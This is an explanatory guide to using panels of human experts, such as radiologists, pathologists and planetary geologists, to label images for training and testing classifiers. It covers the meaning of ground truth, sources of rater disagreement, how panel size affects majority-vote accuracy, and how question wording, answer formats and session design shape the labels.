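# Using panels of human experts to label images for machine learning when the judgement is subjective

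## What an expert panel is asked to supply

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes (tumour or no tumour, volcano or bare rock). Most classifiers learn from a large set of images that researchers have labelled by class, adjusting themselves until their answers come close to the labels. When no instrument supplies the label, somebody has to look at the picture and decide. If that takes training, researchers turn to an expert panel, a group of trained people, such as radiologists or planetary geologists, who each judge the same images.

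Researchers use the labels both to train a program and to test it. During training, the program predicts a class for an image, a procedure measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the program's internal numbers are adjusted slightly to reduce the difference. This repeats over thousands or millions of images. The researchers then run the program on images that were labelled in the same way but not used in training, and count how often its predictions match the labels. The labels that a study treats as correct, in training or testing, are called its ground truth.

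The same people often label both the training images and the test images, so their mistakes can be hard to see. Suppose a panel marks 100 test scans "nodule" or "no nodule" and gets 10 of them wrong. A program that was right about every scan would score 90 percent, while one that had learned to reproduce the panel's labels, errors included, would score 100 percent.

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it meant observations made at the surface to check what an aircraft or satellite had recorded. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in American intelligence papers on aerial reconnaissance from 1964 and in published science from 1965. In machine learning the ground has become a metaphor, as Tollmann observed in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* (2024), and a study's ground truth may consist entirely of people's opinions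 about images.

Researchers looking for volcanoes on Venus had to rely on expert judgement because nobody could go and check. Between 1991 and 1994 the Magellan spacecraft sent back more than 30,000 radar images of the planet, containing perhaps a million small volcanoes. In *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues worked with four geologists, who marked 269 possible volcanoes in four of the images. Different geologists could produce different lists for the same image, and so could one geologist on different days. The team therefore had no true list of volcanoes to use in training a program or in judging whether the program or the geologists did better.

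On Earth, the obstacle is more often cost or harm. A biopsy can settle what a shadow on a lung scan is, but surgeons do not biopsy every patient who has one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need annotators if the truth were available for every item.

### Three kinds of target

A researcher could show a radiologist a chest scan with a small round shadow and ask whether the shadow is cancer, which grade it gets on the hospital's reporting scale, or whether the scan is of good quality. The answers mean different things, even though the same people can give all of them on the same screen and the resulting columns of numbers look alike.

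A radiologist who judges whether a shadow on a scan is cancer is estimating a hidden fact, because the tissue is either malignant or not, regardless of what anyone thinks of the scan. The same is true of experts who look for volcanoes in images of Venus, where Smyth and colleagues call a volcano's presence the "hidden event of interest". In both cases a label is correct only if it matches the fact, so a unanimous panel can be wrong.

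The average of a panel's answers is the share of experts who believe the thing is there. That share is evidence, often good evidence, about whether it is there, but it is not the probability that it is. For example, if cautious radiologists say "cancer" whenever they are afraid of missing one, perhaps three in ten of the scans they all label "cancer" would turn out malignant. Converting the share into a probability requires an external check, meaning evidence from outside the image such as a biopsy or later follow-up. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of tumours on the surface of the eye, treats agreement with the tissue results and agreement with its specialists as "conceptually distinct outcomes". Its three specialists agreed on an assessment of each case without seeing the tissue results.

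A disease grade is different because it is defined by how trained people read what they see, so a better microscope would not reveal a "real" grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer on a system that Donald Gleason developed in 1974. They look at the shape and size of the glands in a tissue sample and assign a pattern, originally from 1 (the most gland-like) to 5 (the least). *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* recounts that later revisions merged patterns 1 and 2 into pattern 3. Tissue that had been a 2 became a 3, although the tissue itself had not changed.

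A "correct" grade is therefore roughly the one competent pathologists would give under the current rules, and the average of a panel's answers estimates what the profession at large would say. One pathologist can still be wrong, by overlooking a gland or misremembering a rule. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing a system that grades prostate biopsies, accordingly uses pathologists' diagnoses as its standard and measures the system by its agreement with them. Pathologists cannot directly observe the underlying fact, which is how aggressive the tumour will prove. A study that follows patients for years can test whether high grades predict bad outcomes, but this tests the grading system more than the label on any one image.

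When the question is about picture quality, the judgement itself is the target, and there is no separate fact to check the answers against. An average estimates the typical opinion of some group, much as a poll does, and it is "correct" if it accurately reflects that group's opinion. A radiologist who finds the scan too grainy when five colleagues find it fine has not made an error. The panel can, however, be made up of the wrong people. Harvey and colleagues count the annotator's identity as a separate source of trouble. They give the example of an AI-generated answer in a task meant to collect human preferences, which fails however sensible its content because no human held the preference.

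These kinds of judgement are not sharply separated. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) places them all on a spectrum from objective to subjective and regards the two pure ends as abstractions that no real task reaches. A study still has to say which kind of judgement it wants, because that determines what agreement among experts shows. Radiologists who all learned the same bad rule of thumb will agree and be wrong about the cancer. If pathologists all apply the same convention, their grade is close to right by definition, since the convention defines the grade. When experts disagree about picture quality, the disagreement may itself be the study's finding.

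### Doubt in the ratings and doubt in the image

A rating is an expert's recorded answer about one image, before anyone combines it with other answers. When ratings of the same image differ, the doubt can come from two sources, which *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) calls annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty comes from the raters or the procedure, and more or better ratings would reduce it. Inherent uncertainty remains because the image does not contain enough information to settle the answer.

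In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked paid raters in the United States, Canada and India whether a given word applied to a given picture. The raters were experienced labellers but not specialists, and could answer yes, no or unsure. When the word was "bird" and the picture was a drawing of a bird, 67 percent of the American raters said yes, 60 percent of the Canadians said no, and all the Indian raters were unsure. This is an example of annotation uncertainty, because the drawing was clear but the raters had no rule on whether a drawn bird counts. One sentence of instructions would probably have removed most of the split. Adding raters alone would not have helped much, since asking more people the same vague question would only have given a more precise estimate of the same split.

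Another picture showed people in white coats, with the word "physician". Half of the Americans, 60 percent of the Canadians and 57 percent of the Indians were unsure, which is sensible because many other people wear white coats. Neither instructions nor expertise can resolve this, because the image lacks the necessary information, such as a name badge. This is inherent uncertainty, and it is a property of the image rather than the world, since the people pictured know whether they are physicians.

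Of 10,668 pairs of picture and word in the collection, 38.5 percent were hard cases like these, with no two-thirds majority for either "yes" or "no". That figure would be lower for everyday photographs, because the people who submitted the pairs were looking for ones that classifiers get wrong.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish "ambiguity", where the instructions lack information, from "impossibility", where the data lack it. A team can fix ambiguity by rewriting the instructions, but impossibility requires reprocessing the data or leaving the item out. They also cite research on annotation managers who assumed that widespread disagreement was due to carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which fixes neither problem.

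A single image can raise both kinds of doubt. The geologists on the Venus project sorted each candidate into one of five types by what they could see, and after long discussion gave each type a probability of being a volcano. They assigned 0.98 to candidates with a clear summit pit, a bright-and-dark pair of radar echoes and an apparent slope, and 0.50 to those with only a summit pit. Two geologists may disagree on whether a slope is visible, and a second look or a third colleague could resolve that. But even when everyone agrees that an image shows only a pit, the probability of a volcano is still 0.50.

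So a bigger panel can't always settle on a single answer. In the statistical models that Stutz and colleagues use, an unlimited number of annotators would normally establish exactly how plausible each answer is, but the answers could still turn out to be equally plausible.

It is difficult to separate the two kinds of doubt using only the ratings. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) treats inconsistency among experts as a direct reflection of irreducible ambiguity. If that were right, counting disagreements would be enough to measure the inherent uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues make a more careful claim, which the bird drawing supports. They write that persistent disagreement among many experienced annotators may well point to an image that cannot be settled, but that unclear instructions can produce the same pattern on an easy image.

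### Six experts and one photograph

Six experts look at one photograph and say whether some feature is present. Four say "present" and two say "absent".

A study can reduce the six ratings to a reference label, which is a single answer for the image. Under a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, the reference label is "present". The study can instead derive a reference distribution, which gives each possible answer a share or a probability, here 4/6 for "present" and 2/6 for "absent". Because six is a small sample, a statistician might move 4/6 somewhat towards 1/2 before calling it a probability. The classifier can receive either a hard label, which names one class, or a soft label, which gives a probability to each class. A reference distribution can be used directly as a soft label.

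| What the study records | Entry for this photograph | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | present | The two dissenting answers. The photograph now looks the same as one on which all six said "present". |
| Reference distribution | 4/6 present, 2/6 absent | Who gave which answer and, once someone writes 4/6 as 0.67, how many people answered. |
| All six ratings | each expert's answer, with a code for the expert | The experts' reasons, their hesitation, and whether any of them would answer the same way next month. |

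Who dissented can matter a good deal. The two experts who said "absent" may be the only ones who specialise in this kind of image, or they may say "absent" to every faint example, in which case their answer reflects their threshold more than the photograph. Someone could check this with a file of all six ratings for each of several hundred images, but not with a column of fractions. The size of the panel matters too, because 0.67 could mean two experts out of three or forty out of sixty, and the second is far more reliable.

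When a panel supplies its full set of ratings, somebody still has to decide what the classifier should learn from them. Basile and colleagues call the step from many ratings to one label "reduction". It can't be reversed, because nobody can recover a four-to-two split from the label "present" alone. Keeping the ratings lets a team reduce them by several rules and compare the results.

Some studies discard their experts' individual ratings. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians discussed 110 images until they agreed unanimously on a diagnosis for each, but the study did not keep their interim ratings, so nobody can now tell which images they disagreed on. Such gaps last as long as the dataset does. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, and they describe a widely used table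 of mushroom characteristics whose compiler grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. The record of which species those were is lost, so later users cannot tell which species are known to be poisonous and which were labelled that way as a precaution.

Stutz and colleagues report the ratings that six dermatologists gave one skin lesion. Each dermatologist could list several conditions in order of likelihood. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another did not list it at all. The other four listed it along with other conditions, and two of them put hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. When the team combined the lists statistically, hemangioma and melanoma were the two most likely conditions. They were so close that their order could switch, yet a single reference label would have to leave one of them out.

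### From images to a scored classifier

Harvey and colleagues divide annotation into four stages: designing the task, managing the annotators and collecting their answers, assessing the quality of the result, and then improving it or fixing the final labels. With the classifier added, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Decide which kind of target the labels are to capture, and gather images.
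2. Choose the experts and settle how many will judge each image.
3. Write the question and the permitted answers, including what an unsure expert should do, and collect the ratings.
4. Measure how far the experts disagree. If the question turns out to be the cause, rewrite it and go back to step 3.
5. Derive a reference label or a reference distribution for each image, and store the ratings as well.
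6. Train the classifier on one part of the images.
7. Score it on the rest, against the panel's labels and, where one exists, against an external check.

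## Choosing the experts and deciding how many

Who counts as an expert depends on what the label should capture. For a hidden fact such as cancer, the best expert is the person whose answers most often match the biopsy, whatever their job title. For a disease grade, the expert needs to know the current grading rules. When researchers want opinions about picture quality, the right raters are the people whose opinions matter to the study, and they may need no training. Parrish and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting labellers from the communities that the finished program will affect.

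Teams often have no biopsies to test candidates against, so they choose people by profession or years of experience, though neither guarantees accuracy. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports on 13 people who read eye photographs for Thailand's national screening programme, looking for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). The seven ophthalmologists, five nurses and one technician all had at least two years' experience and attended a tutorial first. Retina specialists set the reference labels wherever a reader and the classifier under test disagreed about serious disease. Judged by these labels, individual readers caught between 41 and 91 percent of the images that called for a referral.

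Each reader saw images from a different region, so some of this spread may come from the images. Some may also come from differences in caution. The specialists leaned towards referral in doubtful cases, while the readers almost never referred anyone unnecessarily. A reader who misses many cases by the specialists' standard may see the same damage but refer patients only when it is more severe.

It is also hard to measure an expert's accuracy against labels that the expert helped to set. In *Evaluation of focus and deep learning methods for automated image grading* (Sampson, Alonso-Caneiro and colleagues, 2021), three people sorted tiny close-ups of the retina by whether the light-sensitive cone cells were visible. The expert had four years' experience with such images, the intermediate grader two years and the beginner six months. They rated the images alone, then discussed the ones they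 disagreed on and agreed on a label for each. The expert's original ratings matched the agreed labels 97 percent of the time, the intermediate grader's 87 percent and the beginner's 89 percent.

All three graders agreed from the start on 85 percent of the images, so their first answers automatically matched the final label on those. On the other 15 or so in every 100, the expert's first answer became the label about 12 times, the beginner's 4 times and the intermediate grader's twice. Those numbers add up to only 18, so on most disputed images only one grader had first given the answer that became the label, and it was usually the expert. We can't tell from these percentages whether the expert pointed out things the other two had missed or whether they deferred to the expert, who was the study's first author and led the discussions, but tried to speak last.

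Sampson and colleagues use the expert's score of 97 percent as the target for their classifier, which scored 89 percent. This comparison is unfair to the classifier because the expert helped decide the answer key. Sampson and colleagues could have had a second panel label the images instead. They could also have scored each person against a label agreed by the other two, although two less experienced graders would then have been judging the expert.

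### One kind of expert or several

Three retina specialists have had much the same training and will probably understand a question about the retina in the same way. Their combined label is easy to interpret as the view of retina specialists. But their training may have taught them all the same mistake. A mixed panel, with specialists and generalists or people from several countries, schools or professions, can cancel out a habit that only one group has.

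One risk of mixing people is that they may answer different questions. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) asked eye-care professionals, among other things, whether a retinal photograph was good enough to grade. One marked a blurry photograph ungradable because any grade would be a guess. Another also had to guess at the fine detail but accepted the photograph because serious disease seemed unlikely. An average of their answers would be hard to interpret, because the first was judging the photograph and the second was judging the patient.

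Experts can also answer the same question but apply different thresholds. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on eye doctors who ranked cases in much the same order of severity but disagreed about where "severe" begins. On a panel of such doctors, the share who say "severe" depends partly on whether the team happened to recruit strict or lenient doctors.

The ratings of everyday photographs that Parrish and colleagues collected show how much recruitment can affect the labels. Seven Americans, seven Indians and five Canadians judged each picture. For a second drawing of a bird, 92 percent of the American raters accepted the word "bird". Among the Canadians, 40 percent accepted it and the rest were unsure. None of the Indians accepted it, and 86 percent were unsure. A panel with equal numbers from the three countries would report 44 percent "yes", and an all-American panel 92 percent.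 Both figures are valid, but a team that wants to describe a population's view has to recruit raters in that population's proportions.

Across the whole collection, nationality explains less than this extreme case suggests. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Canadians scored 0.38 among themselves. On a similar coefficient for comparing two groups, they scored 0.51 with the Americans and 0.47 with the Indians. They therefore agreed more with either other group than with one another, which would be surprising if Canadians shared a way of seeing pictures. The study also had only five Canadians, so one or two unusual people could have produced a "Canadian" pattern.

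The team then estimated how much of the variation each factor explained by itself, after allowing for differences between individual raters. Country explained 1.0 percent, the word being judged 5.7 percent and how the question was asked 7.9 percent. The figure for country is probably too low, because each rater belongs to one country, so allowing for individuals also removes much of any consistent difference between countries. Still, a team with a vague question will probably gain more from rewriting it than from changing the mix of nationalities.

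Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues drew their retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States. The specialists who graded the severity of retinopathy first held a teleconference and graded a small set of images together, to make sure they used the scale in the same way. A session like this gets experts with different backgrounds to answer the same question. It can also spread one persuasive person's mistake to the rest, so it should cover the rules and exclude the images that the panel will later label. With a mixed panel, it also makes sense to record each expert's background next to their ratings, so that the team can compare the groups on the same images before combining the ratings.

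### Training generalists to do specialists' work

Specialists are scarce and expensive. Schaekermann and colleagues note that optometrists, who are generalists, outnumber ophthalmologists almost five to one, and that few ophthalmologists are retina specialists. They therefore tested whether generalists could learn from specialists' arguments about difficult images.

Three retina specialists labelled 499 photographs independently, and all three agreed on 329. They took turns reviewing the other 170, writing comments and revising their labels, until they agreed or had completed 15 rounds. The researchers made 36 pairs from these disputed photographs. Both photographs in a pair had divided the specialists for the same reason and ended up with the same labels. The researchers put one photograph from each pair in a training set and the other in a test set.

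Ten generalists labelled the training photographs and then saw where their answers differed from those the specialists had agreed on. One group saw only the agreed answers, while the other also read the specialists' discussions. Both groups then labelled the test photographs.

The discussions helped the generalists follow the specialists' reasoning. Those who read them strongly agreed that they understood the answer and could explain it to a colleague in 49 percent of cases, compared with 17.5 percent in the other group. But the discussions led to a significantly larger gain in accuracy on only one of the four diseases, retinal artery occlusion, a blockage in an artery that supplies the retina. Accuracy on that disease rose by 10.6 percentage points among those who read the discussions and by 1.7 points among those who did not. The readers' accuracy on the other three diseases did not change,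 remaining at 61 percent for diabetic retinopathy, 64 percent for damage from high blood pressure and 83 percent for blocked veins.

Even the one success is weak evidence. If there were no real effects, four independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still have about a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of giving at least one false alarm. The study was also small and measured no long-term improvement. "Accuracy" here means agreement with three specialists, so a generalist who learned a mistake from them would count as having improved.

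The generalists who read the discussions also became less confident and found the test cases harder, the opposite of what Schaekermann and colleagues had predicted. This may well be a healthy reaction, since the generalists had just learned that specialists disagreed about the images too.

All of the test photographs came from the one-third of the collection that specialists had disagreed about, so the scores are weak evidence of how generalists would do on ordinary images. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that specialists could label a small set for training and generalists could label the rest. On this evidence, a team that does so should still send disputed images back to the specialists.

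### How many experts for each image

Suppose an image either shows a nodule or does not, and each expert is right 80 percent of the time. If three experts make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five experts, the same calculation gives 94.2 percent.

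Independence is a strong assumption, because experts learn from the same textbooks and can be misled by the same shadow in an image. Suppose all the experts make the same mistake on 10 images in every 100. An expert who is right on 80 of the 100 is then right on 80 of the other 90, or 88.9 percent. If the experts err independently on those 90, a majority vote of three is right on 96.6 percent of them, which is 86.9 of the full 100 images. A majority vote of five is right on 89.0. No panel, however large, can be right on more than 90, because every expert is wrong on the other 10.

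Adding experts can make the labels for hard images less accurate. Suppose each expert is right 90 percent of the time on 80 ordinary images and only 40 percent of the time on 20 hard ones, which again makes 80 percent overall. Each expert is more likely to be wrong than right on a hard image, so a majority vote is wrong even more often. One expert is right on 40 percent of the hard images, a majority of three on 35 percent and a majority of five on 32 percent.

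| Experts who vote | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 10 images in 100 | 20 hard images in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% | 85.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at five experts and then falls back to that of a single expert. Going from one expert to three improves accuracy in every column. Whether seven are worth paying for depends on how often the experts make the same mistakes, which only an external check can show.

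By the same arithmetic, a mixed panel corrects a shared mistake only when the people who share it are a minority. One outsider on a panel of three cannot outvote two graduates of the same school, although the dissent will at least show up in the ratings. Three experts from different schools, whose mistakes were independent, would bring the majority vote back to 89.6 percent.

Experts added to a panel also have to be accurate enough to improve its majority vote. If two generalists who are each right 60 percent of the time join a specialist who is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right only 74.4 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent, so the team would do better to ask the specialist alone. With generalists who are right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 82.6 percent of the time, a small gain for three times as many ratings. Giving the more reliable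 experts more weight can avoid the loss, provided the team can estimate who they are.

A team can also save money by calling the third expert only when the first two disagree. The labels are the same as in a full vote of three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. Two independent experts who are each right 80 percent of the time disagree on 32 percent of images, so the average number of ratings per image falls from 3 to 2.32. However, the team loses the third opinion on the other 68 percent of images, which it would need for a reference distribution or for spotting images on which two experts agreed by accident.

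Many panels are very small. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the published evidence for programs that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved for analysing eye images. Of 167 datasets used to test how accurately the programs diagnosed disease, 29 had labels from one grader, 43 from two and 41 from three or more. The studies did not report the number for the other 54. Most of the studies described their graders, but often only by profession or as "experts", without reporting their years of practice or familiarity with the task.

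A single grader may be enough for an easy question, but one rating per image gives no way to tell how often that grader is wrong. Adding a second grader at least shows where the two disagree.

### More images or more ratings

Money spent rating an image again could have paid for rating a new one. With 3,000 ratings, a team can label 3,000 images once, 1,000 images three times or 100 images thirty times. Using more images makes the result less dependent on the particular images chosen, while collecting more ratings per image makes it less dependent on the particular experts.

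The number of experts each image needs depends on what the team wants from the ratings. Suppose half of all qualified experts would say "present" about an image. A team estimating this share will typically be off by about 29 percentage points with three experts and by 14 with twelve. Halving the error takes four times as many experts. A team that needs only a single answer can use far fewer experts if nearly all of them would agree about the image.

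*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) examined how few ratings are needed to compare two programs reliably, and how to divide them between more items and more ratings per item. For every collection tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough under at least one way of scoring. The workable plan with the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten per item, well above the three to five common in machine learning. Extra ratings per item helped most when the score took account of the whole spread of answers.

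That work treated each rating as if it came from a new person, but usually the same few people rate many items and bring their habits to all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the budget. They simulated two programs, one that gave answers like those of the human raters and another that did the same but with 30 percent of its answers changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show the first program to be better.

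One collection contains social media comments that people rated in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored who had rated which comment, it needed 500 ratings to tell the programs apart by how often each matched the most common human answer. When it kept the batches together, it needed 2,500. A thousand ratings from ten people therefore carry less information than a thousand ratings from a thousand people, for the same reason that experts who make the same mistakes add less to a vote.

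With the batches kept together, the best split between the number of comments and the ratings per comment also depended on the scoring method. The cheapest plan was 2,500 comments with one rating each for matching the most common answer, and 50 comments with 20 ratings each for matching the full spread of answers. This pattern does not always hold, since in a collection of conversations rated for safety, even a comparison based on the most common answer worked best with 40 ratings per conversation.

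The number of ratings needed also grows quickly when the two programs are close in quality. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item under one common measure of error. Few teams could pay 25 radiologists to read 1,000 scans. The data also came from ordinary raters judging comments and conversations, so a team with medical images should apply the same reasoning but run its own simulation on a pilot set instead of copying the numbers.

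One compromise is to collect more ratings for each test item than for each training item. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a large collection of AI-generated visual content rated for quality, obtained at least 3 ratings on average for each training item and at least 12 for each test item. The International Telecommunication Union suggests 15 for this kind of work, which the paper considered impractical for a collection that already cost about $150,000. The split makes sense because a classifier can average out some random errors over many training images, whereas an error in a test label directly affects the score.

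## Asking the question and keeping the ratings independent

Once a team has chosen its experts and decided how many ratings to collect, it must design the session in which each expert rates the images. The wording of the question, the available answers and even the software's default settings can change the labels.

### Writing the definition

A class name alone makes a poor question if raters understand it differently or do not know the word. To test this, Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs used to train many well-known classifiers. They gave 450 photographs, 50 from each of nine categories of musical instrument, to two groups of eight non-experts. One group sorted the photographs by category name, such as "koto" or "electric guitar". The other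 sorted them by visible features taken from the categories' definitions, such as 13 taut strings or a socket for a cable.

Three of the eight people who worked from names never used "koto", a Japanese instrument with 13 strings. The other five applied it to between 39 and 47 photographs each. The people who worked from features did not need to know the name, and all of them found some instruments with 13 strings, although their counts ranged from 16 to 53. When asked for the name afterwards, one of them wrote "biwa", which is a different instrument, and another wrote "I don't know".

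Across all the categories, the standard deviation of the raters' counts averaged 13.2 with names and 8.0 with features. This is a rough measure of agreement, since two people can each label 40 photographs "koto" and choose different ones. For some categories, the counts varied more with features. Those for electric guitars varied about twice as much when people had to look for a socket, partly because one of them mixed up "socket" and "no socket". The socket may also be hard to see, and most people can recognise an electric guitar without looking for it.

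One person in the group with names put 100 photographs under "musical instrument" and none under "stringed instrument" or "keyboard instrument". This was not exactly wrong, because a piano is both a keyboard instrument and a musical instrument. When categories overlap like this, the instructions need a rule, such as "choose the most specific name that fits".

The definition also determines what counts as an error. One photograph shows a guitar-shaped wooden body with no strings. It is a guitar if the outline is enough, but not if a guitar must have six taut strings. A team should settle such cases in writing and show the raters example images from both sides of each boundary.

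It also helps to tell raters what to ignore. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people rate AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5 on image quality, among other things. The instructions described each level and told raters not to lower the quality score for a factual mistake unless the picture also had a visible defect, such as blur. Without that rule, a sharp picture of an impossible machine might get a 5 from one person and a 2 from another.

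### Choosing the answer format

An expert who looks at a small shadow on a lung scan can record the same opinion in at least five forms.

| Answer format | What the expert records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One class | nodule | Whether the expert was nearly certain or nearly undecided |
| One class with confidence | nodule, 70% sure | Which other classes the expert had in mind |
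| Graded scale | "likely present", the third of four steps | How far apart the steps are |
| Ranked list | nodule, then scar, then blood vessel | How much likelier the first is than the second |
| Probability for each class | nodule 70%, scar 20%, blood vessel 10% | Whether this expert is right 70% of the time when writing "70%" |

The first format is the quickest, but it can hide doubt completely. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives the example of an image for which every rater thinks one class is 51 percent likely and another 49 percent. They all choose the more likely class, so the panel looks unanimous even though each member was almost undecided. Asking more people does not help, because they would give the same answer.

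Collins and colleagues tested whether a team could use fewer raters if it asked them for probabilities. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and aeroplane. In an earlier project, about 51 people had rated each image, each naming one class. Collins and colleagues took 1,000 of these images, mostly ones the earlier raters had disagreed on, and recruited 248 online workers, with about six rating each image. Each worker named the most likely class and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show.

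The team then trained classifiers on the averaged answers and measured how far their predictions were from people's answers on other images. Six people's probabilities worked about as well as 51 people's single answers, with errors of 1.37 and 1.33, a difference within the margin of error. Classifiers trained on one hard label per image had an error of 2.03.

The longer format took more working time overall, though. Workers spent a median of 32 seconds per image on it, against 1.8 seconds for naming one class. At those rates, six people using the longer format need 192 seconds per image, while 51 people naming one class need about 92. The longer format suits a team that can find only six specialists, but a team that pays by the hour and has plenty of raters would do better with the short one.

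Asking each person for only the two classes they think most likely, without probabilities, may be a quicker compromise. Collins and colleagues tried training on only those two classes. In a version that used one person's answer at a time, the error was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers. This difference is well within the margin of error, though they conclude that the probabilities help. They estimate that naming two classes would take six people about 77 seconds per image in total. Asking people to mark every impossible class would be impractical with a thousand classes. All of these results come from online workers looking at everyday objects in ten classes, so a medical team should time its own experts before choosing.

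Ranked lists, like the ones the six dermatologists gave for a skin lesion, also let an expert name more than one possibility. Turning the ranks into probabilities takes further assumptions, though. With any format, a team must decide whether to add a "cannot tell" answer and what it will mean.

All the answers should take about the same effort to give. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed. Similarly, a compulsory comment box under "cannot tell" will probably make experts choose that answer less often.

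### Why confidence scores do not compare across people

Raters can bring personal habits to even a carefully explained scale. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) took still images from online videos of events such as weddings, birthday parties and medical procedures. They asked people to set a slider between 0 and 100 percent to show their confidence that an image came from a video of a particular event. The instructions reserved 0 percent for images whose contents could not occur together at such an event and 100 percent for images whose contents could belong to no other event, and defined 50 percent as equally likely either way.

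Sanders and colleagues compared different people's rankings of the images using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, and it averaged 0.67. Five months later, five of the raters rated 60 of their images again, and their new rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with their old ones. So part of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. The researchers suggest that the rest comes from differences in what people notice, what they know and how they turn a feeling of doubt into a number.

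These correlations use only the order of the ratings, so they miss differences in scale. A rater who always gives 20 points more than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague. Yet such differences can distort an average. Suppose two radiologists hold opposite opinions with equal certainty, but one expresses that certainty as 95 percent and the other as 60 percent. The first records a 95 percent chance of a nodule. The second records a 60 percent chance that there is none, which leaves a 40 percent chance of a nodule. The average is 67.5 percent, although the two opinions should cancel out at 50 percent.

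Defining a few points on the scale and having experts practice on images with known answers both reduce this problem. A team can also compare which parts of the scale each expert uses, provided everyone rates a good number of the same images. Measuring how accurate an expert's "90 percent" is requires an external check, such as counting how often biopsies confirm the diagnoses to which that expert gave 90 percent.

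### Running a pilot and qualifying the raters

A pilot is a trial run with a few raters and a small but varied set of images. The team leaves these images out of the final collection. The pilot shows how long an answer takes, which answers nobody uses and where the instructions fail. The raters for *KnowVis* first studied the definitions, examples and common borderline cases. They then rated a pilot set, discussed their disagreements and helped to refine the rules. They had to pass a test against reference answers before the real work began.

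Screening raters with a test against reference answers is appropriate when there is a rule to learn, as in grading a disease. It is riskier when raters are giving opinions, because it selects people who share the taste of whoever wrote the answers. The raters for *KnowVis* took such a test and then judged beauty and overall satisfaction as well as technical quality, so the test may have produced some of their later agreement.

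Sanders and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only for clear mistakes. Honest people can disagree about an ambiguous photograph, but anyone who has read the instructions should give a completely black image at most 5 percent and an image containing text that names the event at least 90 percent. Collins and colleagues looked for contradictions, such as calling a class both the most likely and impossible. They removed people who repeatedly gave such answers, but never excluded anyone for low accuracy alone.

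### Running the session

Each expert should see the images in a different random order. Otherwise the experts will all be tired when they reach the same images, and those images will look harder to label than they are. Collins and colleagues also shuffled the order of the possible answers so that no class always came first.

The other images on the screen can also affect a rating. Sanders and colleagues showed raters six images at a time. In one version, all six came from videos of the same kind of event. In the other, three came from a similar event, such as weddings among birthday parties. Average confidence was at least 95 percent for 16 percent of images in the first version and 19 percent in the second. The difference is small, and may be partly because different people took each version.

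A team can keep some differences in how experts use the software out of the labels by fixing the zoom, contrast and brush size. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior retina specialists to outline signs of diabetic retinopathy on 51 eye photographs, and deliberately gave them no guidance on using the software. One specialist marked about four times as many haemorrhages as either colleague, partly because this specialist switched on the contrast enhancement more often. Many outlines were exactly 10 pixels wide, the default brush size. Some marks for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) were actually dust on the camera lens, which appeared in the same place in different patients' photographs.

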